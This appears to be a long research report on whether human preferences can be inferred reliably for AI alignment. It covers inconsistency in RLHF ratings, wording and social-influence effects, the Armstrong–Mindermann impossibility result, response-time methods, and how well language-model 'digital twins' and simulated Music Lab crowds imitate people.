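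All 44 cases behind the 57% in the table come from ratings that had already differed by at least 15 points, so the figure doesn't estimate how many RLHF ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers don't say how often people gave the same reply a similar score. The 44 cases may not be independent either, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs. The researchers also assigned the categories by judgement, partly according to whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries were classed as non-attitudes.

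Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and none of those four was classed as a non-attitude. The PRISM analysis is therefore better evidence that people give meaningless scores to trivial exchanges than that they have no values. Developers could avoid much of the problem by not asking people to rate greetings.

The broader figures for PRISM need even more caution. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find similar pairs rated by the same person. They report that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. But only 65 of those 136 had identical replies. In most of the others, the prompt was the same but the reply was different, which is a good reason to give a different score.

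### When the wording changes

The harm ratings in the previous section come from the second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find seven pairs of similar requests. They judged that three of these pairs differed only in wording.

| Equivalent pair | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
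|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 | 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 | 65 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions, and 70.8% differed by 15 or less. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

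For the first two pairs, the average barely changed. Any effects of wording on individuals cancelled out, and ordinary rating noise could have produced the same result. Without repeated ratings of identical requests, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% is due to wording. For the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, and collecting more ratings of the same two versions wouldn't remove that gap. But a single researcher judged the two versions equivalent. One of them asks for a way to maximise the reactor's power output, which some people may have read as a less dangerous aim.

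In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be worse than the other, and 7.9% of ratings went clearly the wrong way. These pairs also inflate the study's overall figure for PluriHarms, which counts 240 of 673 pairs of ratings as inconsistent because they differed by at least 15 points. But 106 of those differences were in the direction the researchers expected, according to the rules in the paper's appendix. Researchers can use an embedding to find requests on the same subject, but it isn't a reliable way to check whether those requests deserve the same rating.

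When Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, they measured inconsistency in yet another way. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within each theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. A high ratio can indicate careless rating, but a person can also get one by carefully distinguishing minor privacy violations from serious ones.

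The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and compared the majority's verdict with and without this filter. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% seems to come from adding these two numbers (28 of 150). If so, leaving out the less consistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts, not much more than the 7% changed by leaving out the more consistent ones.

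Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would serve people better. Raters' age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the differences in how consistently they rated, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Can a model of random choice handle this?

A natural objection is that RLHF already allows for changeable answers, because its usual formula for comparisons is a random-utility model, which adds noise to fixed scores. If someone prefers answer A in 75% of the situations where they might be asked, the model represents this as a moderate preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference.

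It works if the situations in the data are a fair sample of those that matter, so that the influences on people's answers balance out. It fails if answers depend systematically on the wording. We can add that influence to the formula as a term $\delta_w$ for each wording $w$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B) + \delta_w)}}$$

The standard formula leaves out $\delta_w$, so the model attributes its effect to the answers. If 80% of people prefer A under one wording and 40% under another, the result depends on how often the developers happened to use each wording.

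| Questions using the first wording | Recorded preference for A | What the standard model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | A is better by 1.2 points |
| 50% | 60% | A is better by 0.4 points |
| 10% | 44% | B is better by 0.2 points |

More data with the same mix of wordings would only make the model more certain of its conclusion. Preference reversals cause a similar problem, since no single set of scores can rank the safer bet higher when people choose between bets and lower when they price them.

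The model also can't distinguish indifference from having no opinion. If people choose A over B half the time, it gives both equal scores, whether people like them equally or haven't thought about either. This hardly matters for two versions of a greeting, but a system might treat two policies on end-of-life care as interchangeable when people would have had a clear preference after learning more.

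A developer can measure $\delta_w$ by assigning wordings at random and adding the term to the model. But not every such effect is a distortion. People's beliefs about a system's abilities should affect how they judge its behaviour, so *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a model that includes both those beliefs and their values.

Even if we could measure $\delta_w$ perfectly, we would still have to decide which wording should count as neutral. When the order of two answers affects the response, we can treat them equally by showing each one first half the time. But if people accept a treatment when they hear its survival rate and refuse it when they hear its mortality rate, we have no particular reason to think that the average of the two responses is what they want.

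## How can the different kinds of preference be told apart?

Besides wording effects, simple experiments can reveal noise, social influence and path dependence. Together they make a procedure for sorting preferences into kinds.

### Four tests

| Test | What researchers vary | What they measure | Passing result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | The date | How many people repeat their answer | Agreement well above the chance level | Reaching the same people twice |
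| Reword or reorder | The wording, or the order of the options | The difference in average answers between versions | No more than sampling error | More people, and a judgement that the versions mean the same |
| Hide others' choices | Whether people see earlier choices | The difference between people who see them and people who don't | No more than sampling error | A group that hasn't already heard what others think |
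| Parallel worlds | The early events, which chance decides separately in each world | The average gap between pairs of worlds | No more than sampling error | Several large groups, kept apart |

The level of agreement expected by chance in the first test depends on how the answers split. If half of people say yes and everyone answers at random, 50% will repeat their answer. If 95% say yes and everyone answers at random with those odds, 90.5% will. A retest agreement of 90% is good evidence of settled opinions in the first case and no evidence in the second. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues set their 15-point threshold for inconsistency at about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's own scores. They note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely contain repeated items, but think repeating even a small subset would be informative.

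The wording test compares averages, so it misses effects that raise some people's scores and lower others'. Asking the same people about both versions can reveal these effects. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to slightly reworded versions of the same content, although some of that may be ordinary noise. Reordering the options is easier than rewording them, and it detects people who pick the first acceptable answer.

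The last two tests detect different things. Suppose everyone sees the same published poll, and support for a policy rises by 10 points as a result. This social influence would push every world in the same direction, so a forecaster could allow for it. In a parallel-worlds experiment, social influence can instead lead separate worlds to different levels of support. A cheaper alternative is to show people randomly chosen levels of support and measure how they respond. Researchers can then use the resulting response curve to simulate whether separate worlds could settle at different levels, though the simulation may go well beyond the data.

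Running parallel worlds takes the most resources. In Music Lab, Salganik and colleagues needed over 7,000 people for each of the first two experiments, which ran for 69 and 83 days. The website sent returning visitors back to their original world, and the researchers excluded data where information might have leaked between groups.

It makes sense to start with the tests that are easier to run, but a question that fails them may still need the harder one. Macy and colleagues found large differences between worlds on issues where few people had settled opinions.

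### Three policy questions

A city could ask 2,000 residents about three proposals: free buses for children, a new way of taxing land, and delivery robots on pavements. As in Music Lab, 400 people would answer alone and 1,600 would answer in eight worlds of 200, where they could see how earlier residents of their world answered. Half of each world would get one wording and half would get another. A month later, the city would ask the people in the worlds again, with the same wording as before.

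| Proposal | Retest agreement | Wording effect | Average gap between worlds | Likely kind of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses | 90% | 2 points | 3 points | Settled |
| Land tax | 60% | 25 points | 5 points | Mostly constructed, or no opinion |
| Delivery robots | 90% | 3 points | 40 points | Firm but path-dependent |

The last two measures need to be compared with sampling error. With 800 people per wording, the standard error of the wording effect is about 2.5 points, so effects of 2 and 3 points could easily be chance. If opinion is evenly split, two worlds of 200 people each would differ by about 4 points on average by chance, so gaps of 3 and 5 points are not evidence of path dependence, while a gap of 40 points clearly is.

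Residents seem to have settled opinions on free buses. If they split roughly evenly, random answers would agree only 50% of the time, far below 90%. A system could learn this preference from an ordinary survey.

Suppose 65% of residents support the land tax under one wording and 40% under the other. People answering at random with those odds would repeat their answer about 53% of the time, so a repeat rate of 60% is only a little better. But residents can't all be choosing by coin toss, because then the wording would make no difference. At least a quarter of them would have answered differently under the other wording. The city should explain the tax and ask again before it treats either figure as public opinion.

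The robots are the hardest case. An average gap of 40 points could mean that support is 85% in four of the worlds and 15% in the other four. (Of the 28 pairs of worlds, 16 would then differ by 70 points and 12 would not differ.) The average over all eight worlds is 50%. If people answering alone also split evenly, comparing only the averages will show no social influence, so researchers have to make the comparison world by world.

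Now suppose that only one of the worlds with 85% support had existed. Researchers there would find that most residents support robots, that 90% give the same answer when asked again, and that wording hardly matters. If residents answered at random with an 85–15 split, only about 75% would repeat their answer, so these opinions are fairly firm. Researchers in a world with 15% support would find equally firm opposition. Each group would conclude that it had found a settled preference, and would be right about the residents it had studied. But neither could learn from surveying individuals in its own world that the majority might easily have held the opposite view.

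The third test doesn't solve this problem in a real society. Researchers can hide a vote count during a survey, but they can't remove the influence of years of conversations and news. Someone who answers alone may still be repeating an opinion that began by chance.

### When history runs only once

Researchers can't observe parallel worlds, but they can compare groups, such as neighbouring towns or countries, that started out alike and then experienced different chance events. If two towns have similar residents and a popular mayor in one happens to endorse the robots, a lasting gap in support suggests path dependence. But the towns may already have differed in some way that nobody measured. News also travels between them, which narrows the gap and makes path dependence harder to detect.

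Staggered releases can help tell the kinds of preference apart if their timing is unrelated to local opinion. A government might draw lots to decide which towns get the robots first. The first towns have no earlier example to follow, while people in later towns hear how others reacted. If later towns tend to agree with whichever early town they happen to hear about, chance reactions in the early towns are probably spreading.

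A website redesign can give researchers a before-and-after comparison, provided that they have a full record and nothing else important changed at the same time. *How digital design shapes political participation* examines social information on the UK government's petition website, which was redesigned in March 2012. Researchers recorded signatures every hour for all 19,789 petitions submitted between August 2011 and February 2013, including petitions that failed, which paper archives often leave out.

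Random seeding gives the clearest evidence, because the researchers themselves decide at random which items get an early advantage. The best example is the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, which ran for five months, according to MIT News. One false upvote raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Aral explains that a high score might normally reflect either a good comment or a lucky start. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the groups were equally good on average, so the first vote must explain the difference. Taylor (2013) describes the result as path dependence in ratings (*Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

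Seeding can't fully replace repeated runs of the same item, though. Each comment still had only one history, so the experiment shows how much a lucky start matters on average, but not which comments would have failed without one or what share of the variance was due to luck. Some influences, such as a president's endorsement, also can't be randomly assigned.

### A preference or a mistake?

Even with a perfect set of parallel worlds, the tests could show that people's answers change, but not which answer reflects what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the ways they fail to pursue it.

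A person can be modelled as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns what the person wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

Suppose Sam chooses fruit for dessert when he orders lunch a day ahead, but takes cake when he chooses at the counter. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

| | What Sam wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
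|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fruit | Well in advance, but badly when he can see cake | Taking his order the day before |
| B | Fruit when he orders ahead, cake at the counter | Perfectly | Leaving him alone |
| C | Cake when he orders ahead, fruit at the counter | He always picks what he wants least | Giving him whatever he turns down |
| D | Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Nothing |

Most people would choose A or B and dismiss the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour gives an observer no grounds for doing so.

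1. Any reward function fits any behaviour. Whatever we suppose Sam wants, we can add a planner that ignores his wants and produces the choices he makes.
2. Watching Sam for longer doesn't help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation. Rawat and Rust describe how observing two different environments can settle some ambiguities about rewards, but that result relies on people pursuing their rewards well.
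3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program for Sam's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any explanation that fits can be turned into his behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, which might take 20 more bits. No explanation can therefore be shorter than 980 bits. But B, C and D are hardly longer than that, because each can copy Sam's behaviour and add a short instruction such as "reward whatever Sam does".
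4. A sensible explanation is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is, and which parts of Sam's behaviour count as biases at all. People disagree about that between cultures, within one culture and even from one conversation to the next, so the information isn't in Sam's behaviour.
5. Every explanation also has a mirror image that is almost equally simple. If we reverse everything Sam wants, and also suppose that he pursues the opposite of what he wants, the two changes cancel out. In symbols, if $(-p)(R)$ means $p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$.

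A machine that accepted the mirror image of the right explanation would always work against Sam. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a proof by Everitt and colleagues that no course of action is safe if every reward function is possible. Whatever the machine does, the loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

Step 4 is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, and the shortest available explanation can still be long. If Sam's behaviour comes from a liking for fruit and a weakness for cake, the shortest program for it may well describe both. Their reasoning would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where someone could "explain" every event with a single law that lists everything that happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

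But the other steps don't depend on this one. The mirror image is as simple as the original, no matter how long the original is. The ambiguity also matters more here than in physics. Any of the four explanations is enough to predict Sam's lunch, but a machine built to help him has to act on one of them.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. In response to their own result, they propose finding a small set of such assumptions and building them into the machine.

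For example, a machine could treat regret as evidence of what someone wanted. If Sam often says after lunch that he wishes he'd had the fruit, A becomes more likely than B. But he might say so only because his doctor is at the table. *Normative assumptions* considers the broader rule of trusting what people say about their own values, which has the same problem because people sometimes lie and have biased views of themselves.

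A more modest assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This rules out C and the other mirror images. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, and others were overconfident or planned only a few steps ahead. The researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then either assumed that people are close to optimal or gave the machine the rewards for some of the tasks.

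The results were mixed. Learning someone's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required replacing an exact planning method with a neural network that only approximated it, and this lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. The researchers recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. The experiment shows that a machine can get past the impossibility proof with fairly mild assumptions, but not that it can do so accurately for real people.

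People may also choose badly because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that a person's choices improve over time. It proves that a machine can infer the person's reward function in some settings, and that no method can guarantee this in others.

The four tests also rest on normative assumptions. A researcher who treats the land-tax result as a failure assumes that what people want shouldn't depend on how a survey describes it. That seems right for a tax but less obvious for a dessert, because Sam might reasonably want different things on different days.

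### Would richer data help?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers what people do, but a machine might also learn from how they decide. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in, and either of two opposite motives could explain her choice. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them.

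An observer could tell which motive Alice had if they could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But to see this by looking inside her brain, they would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Response times are much easier to record. Suppose someone chooses tea 60 times and coffee 40 times. They may still like coffee more on average, if they prefer tea only slightly on the 60 occasions and badly want coffee on the other 40. Economists usually exclude this possibility by making assumptions about the noise in people's choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, proved that response times can replace those assumptions, as long as people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to tea, and $F_{\text{tea}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{coffee}}(t)$ are the shares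 of tea and coffee choices made within $t$ seconds, the condition is

$$(1-p)\,F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \le p\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, if we sort all the choices from fastest to slowest and keep a running count, coffee must never be ahead. If the person made 15 tea choices and 10 coffee choices within the first second, the condition holds so far. If they made 5 tea choices and 12 coffee choices, it fails, and tea's overall majority no longer proves that they prefer it.

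Speed can also show whether someone noticed the difference between two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the usual formula for comparisons:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays, and $\eta$ covers habits such as picking the first answer. If $\eta$ is zero, a small difference that people examine closely ($\Delta = 1$, $\beta = 1$) and a large one that they barely notice ($\Delta = 4$, $\beta = 0.25$) both lead 73% of people to choose A. If each person has a 73% chance of choosing A, they would repeat their choice about 61% of the time in either case, so retesting can't tell the two cases apart. The second case could occur when B contains a serious but subtle error.

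Xing looked at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. The response time contained only about 0.035 bits (a fair coin toss contains 1), so developers would need many response times to learn much. The task also had right answers, unlike most questions about values. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times in reward modelling to estimate how strong people's preferences are.

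These methods deal with noise and inattention better than with bias. If Sam grabs the cake without hesitating, his speed suggests a strong preference for cake, but people also give in to temptation quickly. A machine still needs an assumption about which of the two his speed reflects. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that no amount of data about what people choose can establish what they ought to choose, and that even representing their values with a single utility function is a normative commitment. Some such assumption does seem unavoidable, but it can be modest and open to criticism, and once it is made, more data can do much to distinguish the kinds of preference.

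### Does a chance origin make a value less someone's own?

The residents who support delivery robots hold firm opinions, but they could easily have come to oppose the robots just as firmly. This might seem to be a reason for a system to give their opinions less weight.

Chance plays a part in much of what people care about. If someone had been born in another country, they would probably speak a different first language and support a different football team, and they might well follow a different religion. Few people would say this makes their attachments any less their own. Someone who forms an opinion without hearing what the crowd thinks is still influenced by an upbringing they didn't choose.

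Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an outside influence overrides someone's preferences when it leads the person to act in ways that serve their reward function badly. This definition works only if we already know the reward function. If residents had no opinion about robots before they saw the early votes, we have nothing to compare their present opinion with. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

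The city could tell residents how the other worlds turned out, then ask them again. Residents who had taken the crowd's support as a sign that the robots were safe might change their minds after learning that other crowds reached the opposite view. Those who have come to rely on the robots might still support them. This would show which opinions people keep after learning where those opinions came from. It wouldn't prove that only those opinions are truly their own, because someone can abandon a sincere opinion out of embarrassment or keep a borrowed one out of pride.

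## Can language models that imitate people get round the limit?

The city in the previous section needed 2,000 residents to find out that public opinion could settle for or against delivery robots. Language models might make such tests much cheaper. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a developer can tell one to answer as a particular person would. If the imitation is good enough, a system could question it instead of the person. The system could also put thousands of these imitations in a simulated town and rerun the town's history as often as needed.

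The first idea requires a model that can tell one person from another. The second requires the separate skill of simulating people who react to each other's choices as real people do.

### Copies of a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. They have since repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added a version that also had the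 person's answers to other survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

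Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when retested. The 2024 version of the study reported 85% on this measure, and the newer figures give 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). But giving everyone the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, and so scores 75% on this measure without any information about the individuals. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% the model closed, which is about two thirds. Accuracy can also exceed the retest rate, as we saw with film ratings. If people's two answers vary independently, the best possible accuracy is between 79.5% and about 89%.

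Even so, the model learned something about individuals, since a random fifth of the transcript was enough for 67.1% accuracy. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give some basis for inferring the answer to roughly another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. A system could use such a model to avoid asking people things they have already told it.

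The model with the interview and survey answers did much worse at predicting what people would do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of people's choices in the economic games were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own earlier choices gave an error of 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change.

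### Predicting the average response

Language models have had more success predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and 476 measured effects. An effect might be how much more people support a policy after reading an argument for it. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative range of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, then predicted the effects by comparing the average responses between versions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

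The model's predictions remained accurate for experiments still unpublished when its training data ended, so it wasn't just reproducing published results. Its predictions were less accurate for 15 larger studies that each tested many interventions, but still about as accurate as those of experts.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three arguments raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the model given interviews and survey answers exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9, although the correlation was 0.92. A city could use such a model to choose the most persuasive of several leaflets, but not to predict how many residents that leaflet would persuade.

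### The same people, new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave individual imitation a harder test. They invited people who had already answered over 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They also gave the studies to each person's "digital twin", a language model supplied with all of that person's earlier answers. To measure accuracy, they divided the gap between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

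| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. They improved the correlation more, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people on each question, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of that variation. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

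*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted people's personality questionnaire results from their writing. Many models made predictions close to what is typical of people in general, which can keep the average error low even if they reveal little about any individual. GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits.

### Why averages are easier than people

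Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain these results by splitting each answer into parts. In symbols, person $i$'s answer to question $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = m_j + a_i + c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the average answer to the question, $a_i$ is the person's tendency to give high or low answers in general, $c_{ij}$ is their lasting reaction to this particular question, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Someone might dislike coriander far more than most people do, though nothing in their age, job or politics would suggest it. That dislike belongs to $c_{ij}$.

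A language model can learn a lot about $m_j$ from what people write, and its mistakes about individuals partly cancel in the average. In one dataset, the models' average answers correlated with people's at 0.77. But across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation around the average. To find out how much of this variation was noise, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which people had answered the same questions twice.

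| Part of the variation around the average | Share | How much the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency, $a_i$ | 6.4% | About a third |
| Reaction to the particular question, $c_{ij}$ | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ | 38.8% | – |

Most of what the model missed was therefore stable. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of $c_{ij}$, so a system could have learned much more by asking them. In all four datasets, using the average human answer as the prediction for everyone beat the language model. (This simple method needs some people's answers to the same question, so it can't help with a question that nobody has answered yet.)

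Matching the spread of people's answers isn't enough either. Suppose half of a town loves coriander and half hates it. A simulation could get both the average and the split exactly right while assigning every opinion to the wrong person. Ahn and colleagues found something like this in models trained further on human answers. In one dataset, the training raised the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of $c_{ij}$ than before. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, also found that their twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models or richer information didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed to ask.

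Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because their questions overlapped with the background information. Ahn and colleagues' model recovered about a quarter of $c_{ij}$ on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the others. Political opinions tend to go together, so someone's views on one policy can help predict their views on another. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so politics isn't always easier to predict.

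Language models that imitate people can also get averages wrong. The Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could replace survey respondents. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A system that relied on these twins could infer a consensus where people disagree.

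### Small errors in a crowd

Collective outcomes are even harder to predict, because each person's choice affects the next and errors can build up. The S-shaped curve from earlier in the report shows that a small error can be enough to get the outcome wrong. Suppose an option gets 40% of choices at a tie, and compare two strengths of influence, $b = 2.8$ and $b = 3.2$. When the option has an 80% share, 78% of new people choose it if $b = 2.8$ and 82% do if $b = 3.2$. The two curves never differ by more than 4 percentage points, but the option always loses in the end when $b = 2.8$, while its share can settle at about 89% when $b = 3.2$.

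A simulation could match people's responses to within 4 points at every level of popularity, which would be impressive by the standards of the twin studies, and still wrongly predict whether an early lead will last.

A simulation can get the collective result right even when it gets individuals wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that simulated groups could reproduce the overall course of cooperation in a human experiment, although the agents varied too little and adapted to others' choices differently from people. But matching one known outcome doesn't guarantee matching the next, because agents that follow different rules from people may behave differently from them when the situation changes. Different families of models also produced markedly different levels of cooperation.

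### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues tested these dynamics by repeating Music Lab with 168,480 simulated listeners. They ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 language models. One world was independent and had 1,440 listeners, and the other 16 had 720 each. In eight of those 16, listeners saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, they saw the same counts with the most recommended songs listed first (strong influence).

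The 48 songs were new, so the models couldn't have learned about their popularity in training. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Its recommendations then changed the counts for the next agent.

To measure how far a world departed from independent choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

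$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a song's share of recommendations in that world and $q_i$ is its share when agents choose alone. If the shares are identical, $D$ is zero. Under weak influence, the average divergence was about nine times as high as in the human experiment, and under strong influence it was four times as high.

These multiples need interpretation because $D$ grows faster than the gap in shares. Suppose two songs are equally popular when agents choose alone. If the songs split the choices 60–40 in one world, $D$ is 0.02, and if they split them 80–20 in another, it is 0.19. The gap is three times as large, but the divergence is over nine times as large. The measure of unpredictability from the original Music Lab study grows in proportion to the gaps, so it gives smaller multiples. By that measure, models that reason step by step before answering were modestly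 less predictable than people on average, and the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between models' scores on a general capability index and their divergence was −0.85. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times the human level. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance.

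The language models' worlds also did not reliably correct themselves. Nearly all the human worlds had moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time. Some of the language models' worlds moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the changes averaged about zero. In the strong-influence worlds of all 13 models, songs' popularity among the first 30 agents predicted their later popularity better than their independent appeal did. The worlds might have corrected themselves in longer runs.

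### Is the comparison with people fair?

Hashemi and colleagues call the human results a qualitative benchmark because the two experiments differed in several ways. The agents read lyrics without hearing any music, which may have given them weaker reasons to prefer one song over another. If so, even a modest response to the counts could have a large effect.

The agents also recommended songs to others, whereas people downloaded songs for themselves. A count of earlier recommendations is reasonable evidence of what others will like, so an agent might be right to give it more weight. People could try as many songs as they wanted, but agents had to choose four. When the researchers let agents choose 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained.

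Each population was also made up of copies of one model. Their assigned tastes differed, but whatever made one copy follow the crowd probably affected the rest. A mixture of models might behave differently, and so might agents based on long interviews instead of a few facts. Nobody has yet run the experiment on people with the same lyrics and task.

The comparison between models is more reliable, because all 13 were given the same songs and instructions. Some diverged several times as far as others, so they can't all be good substitutes for the same human crowd. Two researchers who simulated the same town with different models could reach very different conclusions, and without data from real people they wouldn't know which to believe.

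If the trend continues, newer models will herd even less. That would be welcome for AI systems that work together, but it wouldn't necessarily make them better imitations. A model that ignored the crowd completely would never produce the chance hits that real listeners do. A simulation needs agents that follow others as much as people do, and for similar reasons. Most of the models also differed from people in choosing almost evenly across positions on the page, whereas people choosing alone strongly favoured songs in certain positions. A website that used such agents to test a new layout could miss an important part of how the layout affects people.

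Developers could tune the agents to match a response curve measured in real people, like the one in the previous section, but they would still have to ask people.

### What a perfect simulation could tell us

Suppose a developer simulates the city's residents so well that they behave exactly as the real ones would. Support for delivery robots ends up at 85% in half of the runs and at 15% in the other half. The city would then know before any robot arrived that support might end up high or low.

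But the simulation couldn't show whether support would be high or low. A forecast of 50% support has the lowest expected squared error, and it will miss by 35 points whichever outcome occurs. More runs would measure the odds more precisely but wouldn't reduce that miss. The standard error on the 50% chance of high support is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000.

The city could do better by restarting the simulation once the first few hundred residents had taken sides. Perhaps 90% of the new runs would then end in high support.

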